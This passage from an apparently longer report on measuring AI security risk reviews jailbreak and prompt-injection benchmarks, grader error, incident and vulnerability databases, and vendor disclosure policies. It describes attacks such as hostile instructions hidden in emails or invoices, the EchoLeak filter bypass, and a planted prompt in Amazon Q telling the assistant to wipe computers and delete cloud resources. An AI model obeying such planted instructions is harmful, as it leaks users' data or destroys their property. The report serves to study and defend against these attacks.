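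Attacks on language models are also harder to find automatically than attacks on image models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) contrasts image attacks, where simple algorithms break defences far better than people can, with ordinary computer security, where people devise most new attacks. Language models are more like ordinary software in this respect. If testers can't search automatically for the worst case, a defence may survive their attempts only because they didn't think of an attack that works.

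One reply to Rando and colleagues' argument is that researchers have moved from toy problems to the real one, which was bound to be harder. Another is that newer models resist attacks better. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of average attacks but see little improvement against the worst. Their argument applies less well to some prompt injections, because a tester can check directly whether an assistant sent an email it shouldn't have.

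They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on small, well-defined problems. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly proposes tests such as whether an attacker can get a model to use slurs or reveal a hidden key. Such tests would measure whether a model keeps to a rule under attack without having to settle which answers are harmful. Narrow tests would make results easier to compare, but they would also be open to the objection Gilmer and colleagues made about images, that success in the test may be weak evidence of security against real attackers.

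## What experiments on jailbreaks and prompt injection show

Testers cannot try every possible prompt to find the most damaging one, so many jailbreak tests use a fixed set of known attacks. One such test, the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026), compares each system's answers to plain and disguised versions of the same harmful requests. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that develops standard tests for AI.

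### How the jailbreak benchmark works

The team started with 264 plain harmful requests, called seeds, with 24 for each of eleven hazards ranging from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and breaches of privacy. To find them, it ran about 12,000 practice requests on twelve AI systems, kept those that got an unsafe answer from at least two, and ranked these by how many systems answered safely. Two people then chose 24 from the top 75 for each hazard. This procedure favours requests that most systems refuse, so that there are refusals for an attack to overcome. It also means the results don't measure how often systems give unsafe answers to harmful requests in general.

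The team sent each system every seed as written, and again disguised with published jailbreak techniques. In this threat model, the attacker sends a single message and knows nothing about the system's internals. The team had tuned each technique by trying several settings on three models and keeping those that worked best. It used twelve techniques but left one out of the results because of a problem with the grader.

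All eight systems have open weights, so anyone can download them. The team chose them mainly by number of downloads. Five are large, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, and three have at most 31 billion parameters. MLCommons left out closed models, partly because their terms of service may forbid such tests, so the results don't cover the leading commercial chatbots.

A group of language models grades every answer on two scales from 0 to 2. *Legitimisation* measures how far the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and *enablement* measures how far it helps someone carry it out. An answer is unsafe if it scores 2 on either scale, but only enablement counts for privacy and sexual content. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it is therefore unsafe.

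The main result is the Resilience Gap, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced with version 0.5 of the benchmark:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

The eight systems gave 192 answers to plain requests about violent crimes, 24 each. The published rate of 1.56% unsafe answers corresponds to three of them, so 98.44% were safe. Under attack, 83.33% were safe, a drop of 15.11 percentage points.

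### What the benchmark found

The table shows six of the eleven hazards. The counts in brackets come from the published percentages.

| Hazard | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% (3 of 192) | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% (7 of 192) | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% (10 of 192) | 14.78% | 9.57 |
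| Hate | 17.71% (34 of 192) | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% (34 of 192) | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% (39 of 192) | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven | 11.08% (234 of 2,112) | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, the two hazards that systems refused most reliably when asked plainly, have the largest gaps. The team attributes this to these hazards having the most refusal behaviour for an attack to bypass. Small differences in the table mean little, because five fewer unsafe answers to plain requests would have brought the gap for sexual content to about zero.

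The gap varied more between systems than between hazards. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller systems, so it must have averaged roughly zero for the five large ones. Three of the large systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. They may have detected the form of a jailbreak and refused regardless of the content. They may also have failed to interpret the disguised request, or the grader may have failed to interpret the disguised answer. The benchmark can't yet distinguish these explanations. A system that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak may also refuse legitimate requests from novelists, while one that failed to interpret the request may become easier to attack as it gets more capable.

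Version 0.5, from October 2025, gave a much worse picture, but it was a different test.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 39, anonymous | 8, named |
| Input | Text, or text with images | Text |
| Plain requests to text systems | 1,200 over twelve hazards | 264 over eleven hazards |
| Average gap for text systems | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |
| Systems that did at least as well under attack | None | 3 |

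The attacks and the graders also changed, so the smaller gap isn't evidence that models became safer. The average for the three smaller systems in version 1.0 is close to the old figure, which suggests much of the difference comes from the choice of systems.

Tests that send only one message are also limited, because a good result doesn't show that a model will resist attacks in a longer conversation. Cisco, the networking company, tested fifteen models both ways, and for eight of them the attack success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. The rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% in longer conversations, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by about 35 points.

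### When the grader is wrong

To check the grader, MLCommons had people label 859 answers. Nine people labelled each of the first 40 and largely agreed on which were unsafe (a reliability score of 0.88), but only one person labelled each of the rest. Judged by these labels, the grader passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe.

Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe answers would flag at least 37.9% of all answers, even if every system behaved perfectly, but this one flagged only 18.65% under attack. The labelled answers came from a different mix of systems and requests, and probably included fewer plain refusals, which are easy to grade. So nobody can use the published error rates to work out the true rate of unsafe answers under attack.

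MLCommons accepts that the absolute rates are imprecise and grades each system relative to a reference system. This removes some of the error that affects all systems equally, but not error that is greater under attack, which seems likely because disguised requests often produce oddly formatted answers. Suppose 10% of a system's answers are unsafe, with or without an attack. A grader catches all of them, but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers to plain requests and 15% of the safe answers under attack. The measured unsafe rates would be 14.5% and 23.5%, and this false gap of nine points is larger than the benchmark's average gap.

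### Baseline safety and jailbreak robustness

MLCommons treats safety on plain requests and robustness to jailbreaks as related but separate properties. Neither the score on plain requests nor the drop under jailbreaks is enough on its own to choose between chatbots. Suppose chatbot A answers 95% of plain harmful requests safely and 75% of disguised ones, while chatbot B manages 80% and 78%. A is the better choice if users ask plainly, and B is slightly better against people who disguise their requests. B's score drops only 2 points when requests are disguised, compared with 20 for A, but B answers a fifth of plain requests unsafely.

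A taxonomy with one slot for each risk has to combine these properties. It could file "A chatbot helps someone commit a violent crime" under the crime or under the jailbreak, and the results suggest that the better choice depends on the hazard. For violent crimes, 16.67% of answers under attack were unsafe, which is 15.11 percentage points more than without an attack, so the increase makes up about nine-tenths of the rate. For privacy, the rate under attack was 20.60%, and the increase of 2.89 points makes up about a seventh of it. Filing both hazards under security would therefore suit most of the failures on violent crime but few of those on privacy. Most privacy risks in the MIT repository similarly involve no attack, although in these experiments somebody did ask for the private information.

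The benchmark avoids the problem by recording the hazard and the attack separately. Its eleven hazards and eight categories of attack make 88 combinations, each of which could have its own success rate. MLCommons publishes only the totals for each hazard and each category of attack. It withholds the breakdown by system, partly because it can't yet give proper margins of error and partly because the details could help attackers. Separate fields improve the classification, but filling them with reliable numbers takes far more than 24 requests per hazard.

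### How prompt injection tests differ

In a jailbreak test, the tester plays a user who wants to break the rules. To test indirect prompt injection, the tester gives an agent an ordinary task from an innocent user, such as summarising an inbox, and plants hostile instructions in something the agent will read. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instructions, for example by forwarding private messages or making a payment. The action can be harmless in itself, since the building-supply firm's assistant forwards files every day, but it counts as a failure here because an outsider ordered it.

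Because the user is the victim, a successful attack may also have to escape the user's notice. In the public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026), an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left the user unaware of it. If an agent tells the user that it has sent the payroll file to an attacker's address, the file has still leaked, but the firm can react. Testers also have to decide how much of an attack must work for it to count as a success. WASP, a benchmark for agents that use the web, records separately whether the attacker diverted the agent from its task and whether the attacker got what they wanted.

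A tester also has to measure how much useful work the agent still does. An assistant that ignored all email would be immune to malicious email, but it couldn't help its user with any email. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes tests on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks for agents. A filter called PromptGuard discards any document it flags as suspicious, including the information the agent needs from it. Under one attack, an agent with this filter finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

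Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH trained the agent to check whether each action served the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. The training did not visibly reduce one small model's performance on a test without attacks. The model finished 64.95% of the tasks, compared with 61.86% before training, a difference of three tasks. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 attempts still succeeded in up to 10% of forty scenarios that the researchers had chosen as weak spots.

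### What agent tests found in 2026

In the competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack thirteen leading models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%), with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked on 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours and on several model families, so the weakness isn't limited to one company's training.

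Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, runs contests of this kind. The Decoder reported that over 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded in a spring 2025 contest. Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, which appears in the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, had a success rate of 2.8%, with individual models between 0.3% and 11.4%. The similar rates could hide improvement, because each contest had new models, tasks and contestants, and contestants can learn from earlier attacks. The average also depends heavily on who takes part. Only about a quarter of the 4,508 people in the November contest broke any model.

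Gray Swan also turns contest attacks into a fixed benchmark, so new models can be tested on the same attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in December 2026, the chance that at least one of fifteen attacks succeeds ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model. A difference this large is useful to a firm choosing a model, even if the exact figures are uncertain.

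Differences between stronger models are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports two tests by Gray Swan. The first used 1,804 fixed attacks on coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. The second used Shade, an automated attacker that had practised on the same forty coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. The figures below were measured without Anthropic's extra safeguards against prompt injection.

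| Model | Fixed attacks: at least one success in 15 attempts | Shade: share of attempts that succeeded | Shade: scenarios broken in 200 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 was the most robust of the three against fixed attacks, but Opus 5 did better against Shade. With the extra safeguards on, Shade succeeded in 18 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and 11 against Opus 5. Anthropic rightly calls Shade's conditions generous to the attacker, since real attackers can seldom practise on the target's exact tasks. Still, the table shows that calling a model "more robust" is only meaningful for a stated threat model, as with robust accuracy for image classifiers.

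Even the fixed test is updated over time, and a model's score can get worse because the attacks get better. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gave the attack success rate against Opus 5 within fifteen attempts as 2.0%. In September it was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. Other test conditions had also changed, so the additions may not explain the whole increase. Adaptive attacks have also broken many published defences that had looked strong.

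Developers' own figures are even harder to compare. A mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic published prompt injection results for four kinds of use, while OpenAI published them for one, using an internal test based on known attacks. Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. A company that tests more widely may therefore look worse than one that reports less.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

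A success rate per attempt can sound reassuringly low. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Real results usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for an older model tested with very strong attacks.

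| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The main reason is probably that an average mixes easy and hard targets. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time in one scenario and never in another. The average is 10%, so the formula gives an 88% chance of success within twenty attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly break the first scenario and never the second, so the overall chance is about 49%. Shade's results follow this pattern. At 9.26% per attempt, 200 independent attempts on each scenario would almost certainly break all forty, but with Fable 5.1, nine were never broken.

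Attempts can also be near-copies of each other. Researchers whose work Help Net Security describes used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then trained a separate version of the model on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 and the other 4,282. The version trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks. At their strongest, these hijacked it in 19 of 40 scenarios, compared with 11 for the other version. The researchers attribute this to attack tools getting stuck on one trick and rewording it thousands of times. The test was small, but it is a good reason not to judge a vendor's security by the number of attacks the vendor has tried.

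Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. A person who sees why one attempt failed may be more likely to succeed on the next. Anthropic also points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If all thousand agents run on the same model, they will tend to fail on the same emails. A 1% success rate could mean about ten victims per email, or none for most emails and hundreds for the one that works. The average is the same, but the second case is much harder for the model's developer to notice in advance.

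The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as about 2.3% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). The sample was not random, and Anthropic generated attacks of this kind by testing an older model, so a new attack on Opus 5 might do better.

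### From a success rate to a risk

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and a test that treats systems alike can rank how well they resist the attacks it uses. Estimating the risk also requires information about real attackers. Suppose a malicious email has a 1% chance of taking over the building-supply firm's assistant. The firm should expect one success every fifty years if it gets two such emails a year, but twenty successes a year if it gets 2,000. No contest or benchmark measures how many attackers write to the firm, and contestants differ from criminals in what they know and want. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and that they risk detection with each attempt.

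Some testers measure how much effort an attack takes, not just whether it succeeds. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much it cost to break four leading models' safeguards against high-risk misuse. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports times from the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Every model's safeguards were eventually broken, but for some models the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, an improvement that a yes-or-no result would have hidden. Cost and time are also better indicators than a success rate of who could carry out an attack, although an attack that takes a skilled tester seven hours might take a beginner a month, or take ten minutes for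 someone who finds the finished jailbreak online.

The amount of harm is harder to test. In a 2026 dispute over a claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs had not come from the model and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a grader can easily count an answer containing only public information as a success. MLCommons' enablement scale reduces this problem by giving widely available information a score of 1, which isn't enough to make an answer unsafe. The legitimisation scale works against this, because a chatbot that treats a harmful request as routine can score a 2 without giving any useful help.

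## What incident and vulnerability records show

Records of real events give some evidence of how often people attack AI systems outside the laboratory. Incident databases list cases where an AI system caused harm or nearly did, while vulnerability databases list known weaknesses, whether or not anyone has exploited them. An attack can appear in either, both, or neither.

### Incidents sorted by the MIT scheme

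The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The public and specialists submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

The database classifies 988 incidents by the MIT scheme. It places 76 (7.7%) under privacy and security together, and 253 (25.6%) under the robustness category alone. It gives separate figures only for the five largest subdomains, which include neither security nor privacy. Security therefore accounts for at most 7.7% of the incidents, and probably less.

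Two other sources give a better idea of the figure for security alone. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, used a language model to pick out AI incidents from hundreds of millions of news articles in several languages, then sorted them into subdomains like MIT's. Security made up 9.09%. The study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, linked 319 incidents from 2011 to 2024 to the vendors in its sample. Security and robustness together made up 29% of these. Robustness made up at most 25%, the share of the whole domain that contains it, so security made up at least about 4%.

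| Category | AI Incident Database | RiskNet | Incidents linked to vendors | Risks in the MIT repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security (2.2) | At most 7.7% | 9.09% | At least about 4% | 7% |
| Privacy (2.1) | At most 7.7% | 5.92% | 11% | 5% |
| Both together | 7.7% | 15.01% | At least about 15% | 12% |
| Robustness (7.3) | 25.6% | 19.78% | At most about 25% | 8% |

Lists of AI risks include security almost as often as robustness, but robustness failures are much more common in the news. They outnumber security incidents by more than three to one in the AI Incident Database and by more than two to one in RiskNet. In all the sources, attacks on AI systems are a small but noticeable share of publicly reported incidents, but the sources are not independent. RiskNet includes the AI Incident Database's reports, and the vendor study took its incidents from that database.

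The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies the same scheme to a larger set of incidents (1,600, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*). Users can filter its charts by subdomain and year. In its commentary on the charts, the Initiative reports that the share of fraud and scams rose between 2021 and 2025 while the share of robustness failures fell, but it reports no trend for security.

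Even a clear trend in security's share of incidents would be hard to interpret, because the share also depends on how many other incidents are reported. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, largely because of deepfakes. If attacks on AI systems rose from 50 to 75 while all incidents rose from 1,000 to 2,000, security's share would fall from 5% to 3.75% even though attacks had increased by half. In an earlier summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 incidents classified under malicious actors.

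### How the automatic coding works

A language model, rather than a person, sorted these incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sends each incident to the model, Claude Sonnet, twice. The model first summarises the reports and chooses a domain, a subdomain and the causes. It then rates the severity of each kind of harm using only the structured list of harms, because the commentary in news reports had led to mistakes. The tool also saves a short justification for every choice so that readers can see where a classification went wrong.

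Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. That figure doesn't measure how often the tool chose the wrong category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says elsewhere that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article reporting this hasn't been published yet. Experts may also disagree quite often about categories that overlap as much as security, privacy and robustness.

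The published totals suggest a problem with how the tool classified causes. It labeled 416 of the 988 incidents as intentional, but listed a human as the main cause in only 281 and "other" in 8. It must therefore have labeled at least 127 incidents as both intentional and caused mainly by the AI system. Some of these may be deepfake scams, in which a person used the AI system on purpose. Attacks on AI systems could be labeled the same way, so searching the database for "human" and "intentional" would not reliably find them.

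The timing field is also less useful for incidents than for risks. Only 22 incidents (2%) happened before deployment, compared with almost a quarter of the security risks in the MIT repository. This doesn't show that poisoning is rare, because a poisoned model usually does its harm after deployment, and journalists report the harm.

### Why attacks may be missing

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explain that reports of risks that had not led to harm piled up in the queue because they did not fit this definition. They created a separate type of record for these reports, called an issue, and compared issues to vulnerabilities in computer security. If a researcher finds a way to make the building-supply firm's assistant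 send out the payroll file, and the developer fixes the flaw before anyone else tries to use it, the case is an issue rather than an incident.

Other attacks cause harm but stay secret. The study of vendors notes that companies may fix security flaws quietly and that attackers may go undetected, whereas misinformation is made to attract attention. Victims also have little reason to publicise an attack that makes them look careless. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, compared nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities in June 2025. Only one used anonymous reports, and it had 32 entries. Since 2025, MITRE has run a site where companies can report attacks in confidence, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The site may help defenders learn from each other, but confidential reports do not add to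 public counts.

A company may also fail to notice an attack. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. People can notice a chatbot's rude answer more easily than they can notice that an assistant has copied a file to a stranger because of instructions hidden in white text in an invoice.

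Some undetected attacks may be in the database as other kinds of failure. If an attacker's stickers make a self-driving car misread a stop sign and nobody finds them, the crash looks like a robustness failure. Such errors lower the security count and raise the robustness count, so the true gap between them could be smaller than the recorded one. Nobody knows how much smaller, because the number of undetected attacks is unknown.

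Even well-known attacks are hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeated failures of the same kind are one incident or many. A malicious email that takes over AI assistants at a thousand firms could be recorded as one incident, and a thousand separate scams with deepfaked voices could be recorded as many. They also point out that aviation and other high-risk fields systematically collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

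Counts also need to be compared with how much people use the systems. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates exposure as well as harm, to distinguish more harmful systems from those that are merely more widely used. If twice as many firms have email assistants and twice as many suffer attacks, each firm's risk is unchanged. Neither the number of attacks on AI systems nor the number of exposed systems is well known.

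Incident records are still useful. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges the reporting bias but treats public incidents as reasonable material for testing a taxonomy. They show which harms occur outside the laboratory, and a category that coders can't apply to real cases needs work. Incident records are much weaker evidence that attacks on AI are rare.

### Sorting incidents by technical weakness

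In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) report sorting more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database by hand into 29 groups of technical vulnerabilities. The groups include hallucination, biased training data and too little monitoring, so "vulnerability" here covers much more than weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

Five of the groups clearly fit the security category:

| Group | Incidents |
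|---|---|
| Prompt injection and manipulation | 42 |
| Training data poisoning | 31 |
| Adversarial input attacks | 17 |
| Injection through the supply chain or a pretrained model | 15 |
| Model extraction or cloning | 12 |
| Total | 117 |

These 117 incidents are already more than the 76 that the automatic coding put under privacy and security together. Attacks could make up about 10% or 19% of the database, depending on whether the total is 1,200 incidents or the 624 reached by adding up the counts for all 29 groups.

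The difference from the MIT coding is probably mostly due to what each scheme classifies. If someone tricks a chatbot into writing insults, CORTEX can record the trick, while a coder using the MIT scheme may record the insults under toxic content. Some CORTEX labels also seem to be applied loosely. Apruzzese and colleagues found no incidents involving adversarial examples in the database in 2022, and CORTEX has 17 only three years later. It also has 14 for membership inference and related attacks, which are known mainly from research.

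CORTEX uses the counts to estimate risk. Each group gets a likelihood L from 0 to 5, based on how its number of incidents ranks against the others, and an impact I on the same scale. The first stage of the score is

U(L, I) = 1 − e^(−k·L·I)

where a larger k makes the score rise faster. Muhammad and colleagues suggest a k of 4 or 5 for a strong reaction to high risks. If L and I went into the formula on their original scales, even the lowest non-zero pair, 1 and 1, would score 0.98 with k = 4, and nearly every group would look equally dangerous. The product therefore needs rescaling first. Later stages adjust the result for the setting, regulation and remaining safeguards, and run 10,000 simulations to show how uncertain it is.

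The simulations can't correct for missing incidents. Their default range for likelihood is 10% above or below the starting value, which is based on public reports. A company whose model a rival has cloned may never find out or keep quiet, so model extraction has few reported incidents and gets a low likelihood. If only one theft in ten became public, the real number would be ten times the reported number, far outside that range.

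### How people record flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly reported software flaw a number, so people know they are discussing the same one. The related Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general types of mistake, such as failing to check input. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Reporting to CVE is voluntary.

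Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 AI-related CVE entries from 2025, or 4.42% of all entries that year. The number had grown by 34.6%, about twice as fast as the list as a whole. Trend Micro sells security products, and its count can include ordinary programming errors in software that happens to run AI. Even so, the count for that one year is far higher than the number of security incidents, which make up at most 76 of the 988 classified incidents recorded over many years. Most recorded flaws don't seem to lead to publicly reported harm.

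Bieringer and colleagues argue that the CVE system is a poor fit for attacks on what a model has learned. They give several reasons:

- **Others can't check the flaw.** Anyone can usually inspect the software named in a CVE entry, but companies keep their models and training data secret.
- **The weakness is already known.** Almost any model that accepts outside input is open to some adversarial example, so an entry saying that one more model has this weakness adds little.
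- **There are too many variants.** A programming error is one thing to fix, but an attacker may be able to produce a new harmful input for every query.
- **There may be no fix.** Researchers usually give a software company time to repair a flaw before they publish it. If the company can't repair it, there is no obvious date to publish.
- **The cause may be impossible to prove.** Bad behaviour could come from the training data, from a model someone else supplied, or from the code.
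- **Severity depends on the use.** A vision model that confuses red and green is dangerous in a car but only a nuisance at a supermarket checkout that has to recognise apples.

One proposal is to record which weaknesses attackers exploit, with details of the system and its purpose, instead of listing every weakness. Researchers could also send developers harmful inputs in batches, which the developers could use when they next strengthen their models. If a company can't reveal its model, it could describe the cause of the weakness and reproduce the attack on a public model.

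The CVE system works reasonably well when an attack on an AI product has a definite result that the vendor can prevent, so Bieringer and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call the attempt to adapt existing systems "doomed to fail". EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, is listed as CVE-2025-32711. Researchers at Aim Labs devised the attack in January 2025 and told Microsoft, and the CVE entry appeared that June. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack combined several steps, including getting past Microsoft's prompt injection filter and a safeguard that removes links. A vendor can block particular steps like these without solving prompt injection in general.

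In the copy of the entry kept by GCVE (2025), a system for numbering vulnerabilities, the title is "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". This names the product and the loss of confidentiality but not the technique, so a search of titles alone for "prompt injection" would miss it. The copy also includes a forecast from November 2026 that gives about a 7% chance that someone will try to exploit the flaw, higher than the forecast for 94% of flaws. This figure is hard to interpret because Microsoft runs the service on its own computers and has already patched it.

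Specialised databases also have gaps. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* found 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), nearly all from 2022 and 2023. AVID divides its entries into security, ethics and performance. One report, filed under ethics, involves no attacker and describes a model that judged the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. AVID's detailed chart puts privacy under performance, making it another scheme that does not pair privacy with security.

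Security teams share signs of an attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file, so that other companies' software can look for an exact match. The same study explains that exact matching fails if an attacker rewords a malicious prompt, which takes only a moment. It therefore reviews ways to measure how similar a new input is to a known malicious one.

### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

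A flaw is more likely to be recorded if the vendor accepts reports. The study of disclosure policies examined 264 companies from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research company, and found that 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, although others may accept them under general rules.

The table shows how the policies treat several kinds of problem. Each number is a count of mentions, so the percentages come from small samples.

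| Problem | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Vendors were most willing to accept reports of attacks that reach someone else's data or take the company's property. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing all of them may be impossible. The first reason makes sense when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but it is less convincing when a user gets instructions for a weapon, because the possible victims are outside the session. Under the second reason, a vendor could exclude a serious weakness because it is hard to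 fix.

Companies that exclude jailbreaks from a reward programme may still handle them elsewhere. Eight vendors, including OpenAI, direct reports about AI behaviour to a separate channel. Anthropic has a separate programme focused on jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. But a report emailed to a safety team may never get a public number, and a jailbreak often has no obvious victim, so it may not reach an incident database. Public records are therefore especially likely to miss jailbreaks, which are among the attacks that researchers have tested most.

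The study also compared company policies with research. It combined published classifications into six categories of AI vulnerability, then used these categories to sort 359 papers from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. About a quarter of the papers dealt with extracting models or reconstructing their data. Researchers had published the first extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

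Public incidents are quite different, with discrimination, toxic content and misinformation making up 41% of those linked to vendors. Only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. Researchers and security teams may be preparing for attacks that seldom happen, or they may know about attacks that the press doesn't. This comparison can't show which is true, because successful model theft would leave little for journalists to report.

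### Following one attack through the records

In July 2025, someone planted a prompt in Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers, with instructions to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. The person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that they had submitted a change to the project's public code on 13 July and received administrator access, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Amazon released version 1.84.0, which included the prompt, on 17 July.

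TechRadar's *Hacker adds potentially catastrophic prompt to Amazon's AI coding service* reports that the prompt did not work. Amazon told Fortune (2025) that no customer resources were affected. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, so a working prompt could have done a lot of damage, although not all of those copies would have had the new release.

The AI Incident Database has an entry for the attack, which includes press articles and Amazon's security notice. The attack fits the database's definition of an incident because it was a near harm. Under the MIT scheme, it belongs in the security category, with a human cause and intentional harm. Its timing is harder to classify because the attacker changed the software before Amazon released the compromised version, but customers were already using earlier versions.

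The technique also fits more than one label. The attacker first exploited what Amazon called a known issue in two code repositories, an ordinary software supply chain problem. The harmful content was a prompt meant for a language model. CORTEX has separate groups for supply chain problems and malicious prompts, and allows only one group per incident. Fixing the repositories would have stopped this attack, but the assistant would still have followed a malicious prompt that arrived another way.

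Whether the event counts as an incident depends on the definition. The first four definitions in the table and the text of the California law come from the comparison by Sidhu and colleagues.

| Definition | Does harm that nearly happened count? | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Incident |
| AIAAIC, another public repository | Yes | Probably an incident |
| OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | No | Not an incident |
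| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No | Not reportable |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Only in a narrow case in which a model deceives its developer | Not reportable |

Under the California law, a developer has to report the theft of an advanced model's weights, the learned values that make up the model, only if the theft results in death or injury. The theft of a leading company's most valuable model might therefore not count as a critical safety incident. Records based on such duties would be better for tracking serious harm than for tracking attacks.

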